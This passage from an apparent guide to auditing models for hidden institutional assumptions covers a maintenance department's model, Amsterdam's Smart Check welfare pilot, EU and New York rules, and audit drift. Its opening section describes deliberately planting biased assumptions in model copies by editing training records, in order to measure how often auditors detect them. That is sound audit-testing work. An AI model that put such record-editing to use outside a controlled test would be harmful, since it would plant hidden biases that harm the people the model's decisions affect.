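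2. **Edit a copy of the records.** Suppose contractors wrote 4,000 of the 20,000 reports, and staff marked 1,600 of these, or 40%, as urgent. Changing 480 of them to routine lowers the share to 28%, a 12-point habit like the one against Riverside. The editor should choose borderline reports and rewrite any comments that contradict the new decision. For a clean copy, the editor makes the same number of changes to urgent reports chosen without regard to who wrote them.
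3. **Train the copies.** Use the same base model and settings as for the department's real model. Plant different assumptions in different copies, some of them stronger than 12 points and some that depend on two facts.
4. **Check that the planting worked.** Run paired tests on every copy, and compare its ordinary work with the real model's. Discard copies that did not learn the assumption or that write noticeably worse. This check matters even for published models. Kane and colleagues screened AuditBench's smaller models for clear signs of the planted behaviour and used only seven, which covered half of the 14 behaviours.
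5. **Hide the answers.** Give the auditors planted and clean copies in random order, without saying how many of each there are. They should have the same access, tools and time as in the real audit. If they will normally see the training records, give them the edited version for each copy, but not the original, since comparing the two would reveal the changes.
6. **Score the reports.** Decide beforehand how specific a correct answer must be and how many claims an auditor may make. "The model distrusts contractors" should count, but "the model may treat some sources unfairly" should not. Someone who does not know which copy a report concerns should sort its claims.
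7. **Investigate the other claims.** Every copy also contains the department's real assumptions, so an auditor who reports a distrust of Riverside has not raised a false alarm. Run paired tests on unexpected claims, and count as false only those that the tests had a good chance of confirming but did not.

Ten planted copies would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the auditors found six of the ten assumptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 88%. With the same 30% starting probability and 10% false-alarm rate, the real model would then have a 5% to 26% chance of containing the assumption after a clean audit. If the auditors found 18 of 30, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 41% and 77%.

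Once the test is over, the department should also label the planted copies clearly and store them away from its working systems. Otherwise, somebody could use one in the department's work and introduce an assumption that its staff never had.

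## Deciding what to correct, keep and report

Once paired tests have confirmed that the maintenance department's model marks down Riverside's reports, somebody has to decide whether it should. Riverside may exaggerate its faults, in which case a model that gave every site's reports equal weight would send engineers to the wrong places. The decision depends on whether the assumption predicts the outcome that matters, whether it is lawful, whether the organisation would endorse it in writing, and who is harmed when it is wrong.

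### Judging an assumption

The department could check whether the distrust is justified by having engineers inspect a random sample of the problems reported at every site, regardless of how urgent staff had thought them. Suppose the engineers judge 38% of Riverside's reports and 42% of other sites' reports to be urgent. Staff had marked 30% and 42% as urgent, so about a third of their 12-point gap would reflect a real difference. With 500 inspections at Riverside and 500 elsewhere, the engineers' 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. The department could not be sure that Riverside exaggerates at all, but could be fairly confident that staff discount its reports too heavily.

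An accurate assumption can still be unlawful. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. An organisation can also break the law by concealing a factor it may lawfully use. US lenders must give refused applicants the specific reasons, either automatically or on request. If the hypothetical lender's letters cite income when a job change led to the refusal, the letters may be unlawful even if counting job changes is lawful.

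To test whether the organisation endorses the assumption, the auditor can write it as a policy statement and ask a senior manager to sign it. A lender might well sign "We approve fewer people who have recently changed jobs, because they repay less often", and attach the repayment figures. A benefits office would probably hesitate over "We treat a missed appointment as a sign of bad faith". A signature is weak evidence that the assumption is right, since managers may make the same assumption, but it makes someone responsible for it.

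The model's mistakes often harm people outside the department. If it wrongly marks a Riverside report as routine, Riverside's staff work beside a dangerous machine, whereas wrongly marking one as urgent wastes a visit by the department. The inspection figures leave real doubt about Riverside, but because the first mistake is worse, there is good reason to correct the model anyway.

### Expertise that nobody wrote down

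There are good reasons to leave sound tacit expertise alone. Experienced staff respond to combinations of details that they cannot fully explain, and a written rule is usually cruder than their judgement. An engineer may doubt Riverside's reports only when a vibration alarm arrives without a temperature reading, but when asked to explain may say that Riverside exaggerates. Publishing a rule can also make it useless. Fraudsters who learn that claims handlers check invoices full of round numbers more closely will stop using round numbers.

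If the organisation wants to keep an assumption that an auditor has named, it should state the assumption and defend it with evidence. It can no longer say that the assumption cannot be put into words. The model will also apply it to far more cases than any one employee did, perhaps without the employee's second thoughts, and people cannot challenge a reason they have not been told.

The organisation can describe roughly what the model does and how well it works while letting the model keep using the finer pattern, so it need not replace the judgement with a crude rule. If publication would help fraudsters, the organisation can give the full description to a regulator or an independent auditor instead. Cases without outcomes to check are harder. A lender that never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid cannot show that its distrust of job-changers is expertise, and it should also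 admit that.

### Remedies and their risks

When the recorded quantity is a poor proxy for what matters, the natural remedy is to change the target. Replacing cost with the number of chronic conditions helped in the hospital experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues, but the new target assumes that illness gets diagnosed, so it misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

Relabelling keeps the target and has people decide the old cases again. The department could hide the site names and ask engineers to re-mark Riverside's reports, mixed with reports from elsewhere. The engineers could still recognise Riverside from the wording, and they would repeat any beliefs they share about other things, such as old pumps. If Riverside does exaggerate, hiding its name also removes useful information.

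Reweighting leaves every label as it is but changes how much each record counts in training. A common formula is:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Riverside wrote 10% of the department's reports. Staff marked 40.8% of all reports as urgent, and 3% of all reports were both urgent and from Riverside. An urgent Riverside report therefore gets a weight of 0.10 × 0.408 / 0.03, or 1.36, and a routine one gets 0.85. With these weights, the urgent share is 40.8% both for Riverside and for the other sites. Using them amounts to assuming that Riverside's faults are as serious as those at the other sites. If they are not, the weighting will train a new error into the model.

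Removing a cue is the simplest remedy but often the worst, because the model can use a proxy instead, as the lender's model did with house moves. In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a better method, which is to keep the cue during training and neutralise it afterwards. The lender would train the model on job dates and addresses together, so that the model attributes the whole penalty to job changes and none to moving. For each new applicant, the lender would then average the model's predictions for a recent job and a long-held one. Everyone with the same income and debt would have a 65% chance of approval, whether or not they had moved. This method only works if the organisation recorded the cue.

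A fine-tuned language model is usually corrected by fixing the records and training again. The effect may be small, as it was when Paulo and colleagues removed their most influential examples. Retraining can also affect how the model treats factors nobody meant to change, so the auditor has to repeat all the paired tests, including those that found nothing.

Keeping a human in charge of the decision helps only if that person is able and willing to disagree with the model. The hospital doctors who reviewed the cost-based scores corrected little of the problem. In the maintenance department, the reviewer might be one of the people whose distrust the model learned. A better reviewer would be someone from another department who reads each report before seeing the model's answer.

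### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on one model and let outsiders examine the results. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center also published their article, as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt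 collection.

The city took far more precautions than Rotterdam had with its welfare-fraud model:

- It chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.
- The model used only 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.
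- It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved. The Dutch government's public entry for the model, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, also lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment.
- It presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates.

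The Participation Council's comments led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the Council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everybody was "disproportionate".

The training data had familiar weaknesses. It came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the records had that label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients.

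The city then had to choose a definition of fairness. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model under four definitions.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
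| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose the measure in the second row, reasoning that wrongful investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal share of them.

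A simple identity connects the other three rows:

share flagged = (share of the innocent flagged) × (1 − *p*) / (share of flags that are wrong)

Here *p* is the proportion of a group that the labels count as worth investigating. The table's figures imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. When *p* differs between groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise all three measures. A model that starts out unequal on every measure can still improve on several at once, so the identity does not imply Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. All four measures also depend on the labels. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, *p* would be wrong and none of the measures would reveal it.

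Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. The rate for people with a non-Western nationality was almost twice that for people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

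The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model had therefore not simply copied the caseworkers' first check.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for people with nothing to investigate. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap, which the city had not checked for, widened too.

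### The pilot and the decision to stop

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged the same groups.

The extra investigations probably happened because the model learned from data in which most people deserved investigation, which made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean 80 men and about 98 women, which could easily happen at random. If it wrongly flagged 30% of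 the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The accounts also differ on the pilot's design. The Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports' methodology describes the model fully replacing them, which would have prevented a direct comparison.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

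Not everyone who had worked on Smart Check agreed that stopping it was the fair choice. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city had promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

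Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought the project was a bad idea however carefully the city carried it out. He had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. He suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, and said the council had always said so. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, similarly argues for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of applying "some optimization on top".

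Berkers's point is strong because when an organisation finds an assumption in its model, its staff usually share it. Withdrawing the model ends the model's errors but does not change the staff's decisions. De Zwart and the council, however, were asking whether the city should be looking for suspects among all its welfare applicants at all, a question no fairness measure could have answered.

### What European law requires

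Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, individual credit scoring and public benefits. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, requires developers to have suitable practices for "the formulation of assumptions", especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. The article emphasises cases in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a benefits office investigates the people its model flags and trains the model on the results.

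A developer who had to write down "spending measures need equally well for every patient" might have thought to check it. But developers can only write down assumptions they know they are making. The duty to examine biases also applies to assumptions they haven't noticed, though it covers only certain harms. The maintenance department's distrust of Riverside would probably fall outside that duty unless it put somebody in danger, and the department's model might not count as high-risk.

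As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed their August 2026 start, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared.

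The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which already applies. An auditor often cannot test for ethnic bias without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law normally protects as sensitive data. Article 4a allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would be adequate. It covers organisations that develop or use AI systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk.

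One condition is that no other party may access the sensitive data, which could be a problem for an outside auditor. One possible solution is the arrangement Amsterdam made with journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. However, the auditor then has to trust the organisation's results, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its own.

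### New York's annual bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower but has been in force since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, using an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

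Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish.

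Enforcement has been weak too. The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the department published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Even full compliance would leave many institutional assumptions undetected. Suppose an employer's tool, like the hypothetical lender, accepted 50% of recent job-changers and 80% of everyone else. If half of the women and half of the men have recently changed jobs, both groups have a selection rate of 65% and the impact ratio is 1. If 60% of women and 40% of men have recently changed jobs, the rates are 62% and 68%, and the ratio is 0.91, which is still above four-fifths.

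A test of group outcomes can also miss two assumptions that cancel each other out, such as one that favours women and another that penalises career breaks. It doesn't count people who never applied because staff had discouraged them. The test gives some evidence about discrimination, but it cannot detect other unstated beliefs, such as a preference about suppliers, sites or types of machine, because these involve no protected group.

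### How long a result stays true

Organisations that audit a model once a year assume that it stays much the same for that year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this by repeating one audit three times over 13 months. Language models read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university changed. Each run used 216 founder profiles 25 times each, and the whole study took 248,400 requests.

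Only one of the four models audited in September 2025 was still available under the same name a year later. It was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which customers would expect to stay unchanged. The table gives some of its results as Cohen's *d*, the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means higher average investment for the group named.

| Founder's characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
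|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with a White American one | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with a US one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

A joint test of nine such effects showed that the pattern had changed over the year (*p* = 0.005). But no single change was significant when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, not the thousands of requests, as the independent units and corrected for multiple tests. These results support the conclusion that the 2025 audit no longer described the model accurately, but they do not establish that the preference for French names had disappeared.

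The cause of the change is also unknown. The prompts were identical in both years, so their wording did not cause it. OpenAI could have changed how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the name. The 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, so the comparison relies on the program that sent the requests. Facchini also developed the explanation after seeing the results of the first two rounds.

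Some of the bias was persistent. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the baseline pitch, across models from five companies. But its form could change in newer models. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more on average. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

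Companies that buy access to a model have little control over any of this. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a model's retirement, though their policies promised six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the change in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

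An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can keep it unchanged. If it fine-tunes a provider's model instead, the provider may retire the base model, and the organisation will then have to fine-tune a replacement on the same records. The new model will probably learn some of the same assumptions, since they are still in the records, but their effects may be stronger or weaker, and the new base model will add its own preferences.

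### What to record and when to repeat the audit

A report has to give enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests and see whether anything has changed. It also has to go to someone who must act on it. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to accountability. They count an assessment as an audit only if the assessors are independent of the team that built the system, though both may work for the same company.

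The table shows what the maintenance department might record about Riverside.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and version requested, version that answered, date, base model, version of the training records |
| Test | All 1,000 pairs, exact instructions, settings, and the rule for counting a report as urgent |
| Finding | Urgent 9 points less often for Riverside (95% interval 6.5 to 11.5) |
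| Source | About 6 points from the department's records (2.7 to 9.3), by comparison with a neutral model |
| Accuracy | Inspections suggest that staff discount Riverside's reports too heavily |
| Who bears the errors | People working at Riverside |
| Decision | Correct by relabelling with site names hidden; the head of maintenance is responsible |
| Result of the correction | New gap for Riverside, and repeated tests of all the other factors |
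| Factors with no clear effect | Full list, with the smallest effect each test could reliably have detected |
| Limits of the search | Methods used, and how often they found planted assumptions |

An assumption the department decides to keep also needs an entry, with the evidence for the assumption and the name of whoever approved keeping it. Otherwise the next auditor will find it again and won't know whether anyone considered it.

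The department should repeat the audit after any event that could change the model's answers, even if no audit is scheduled. Facchini recommends treating a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the version that answers as a trigger. For a model trained on an organisation's own records, the triggers should also include new training data, new instructions to the model, a different cut-off, any attempt to correct an assumption and a change in the cases. For example, if Riverside replaces its old machines, the distrust may become less accurate even though the model has not changed.

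Some changes come without notice, so the department should also rerun a fixed set of pairs every month. If each run measures the Riverside gap with a standard error of 1.27 points and the runs' errors are independent, comparing two runs would detect a change of about 5 points 80% of the time. Smaller changes could go unnoticed for months. The monthly check covers only the factors already on the list, so the department also needs a full audit from time to time to look for assumptions nobody has suspected.
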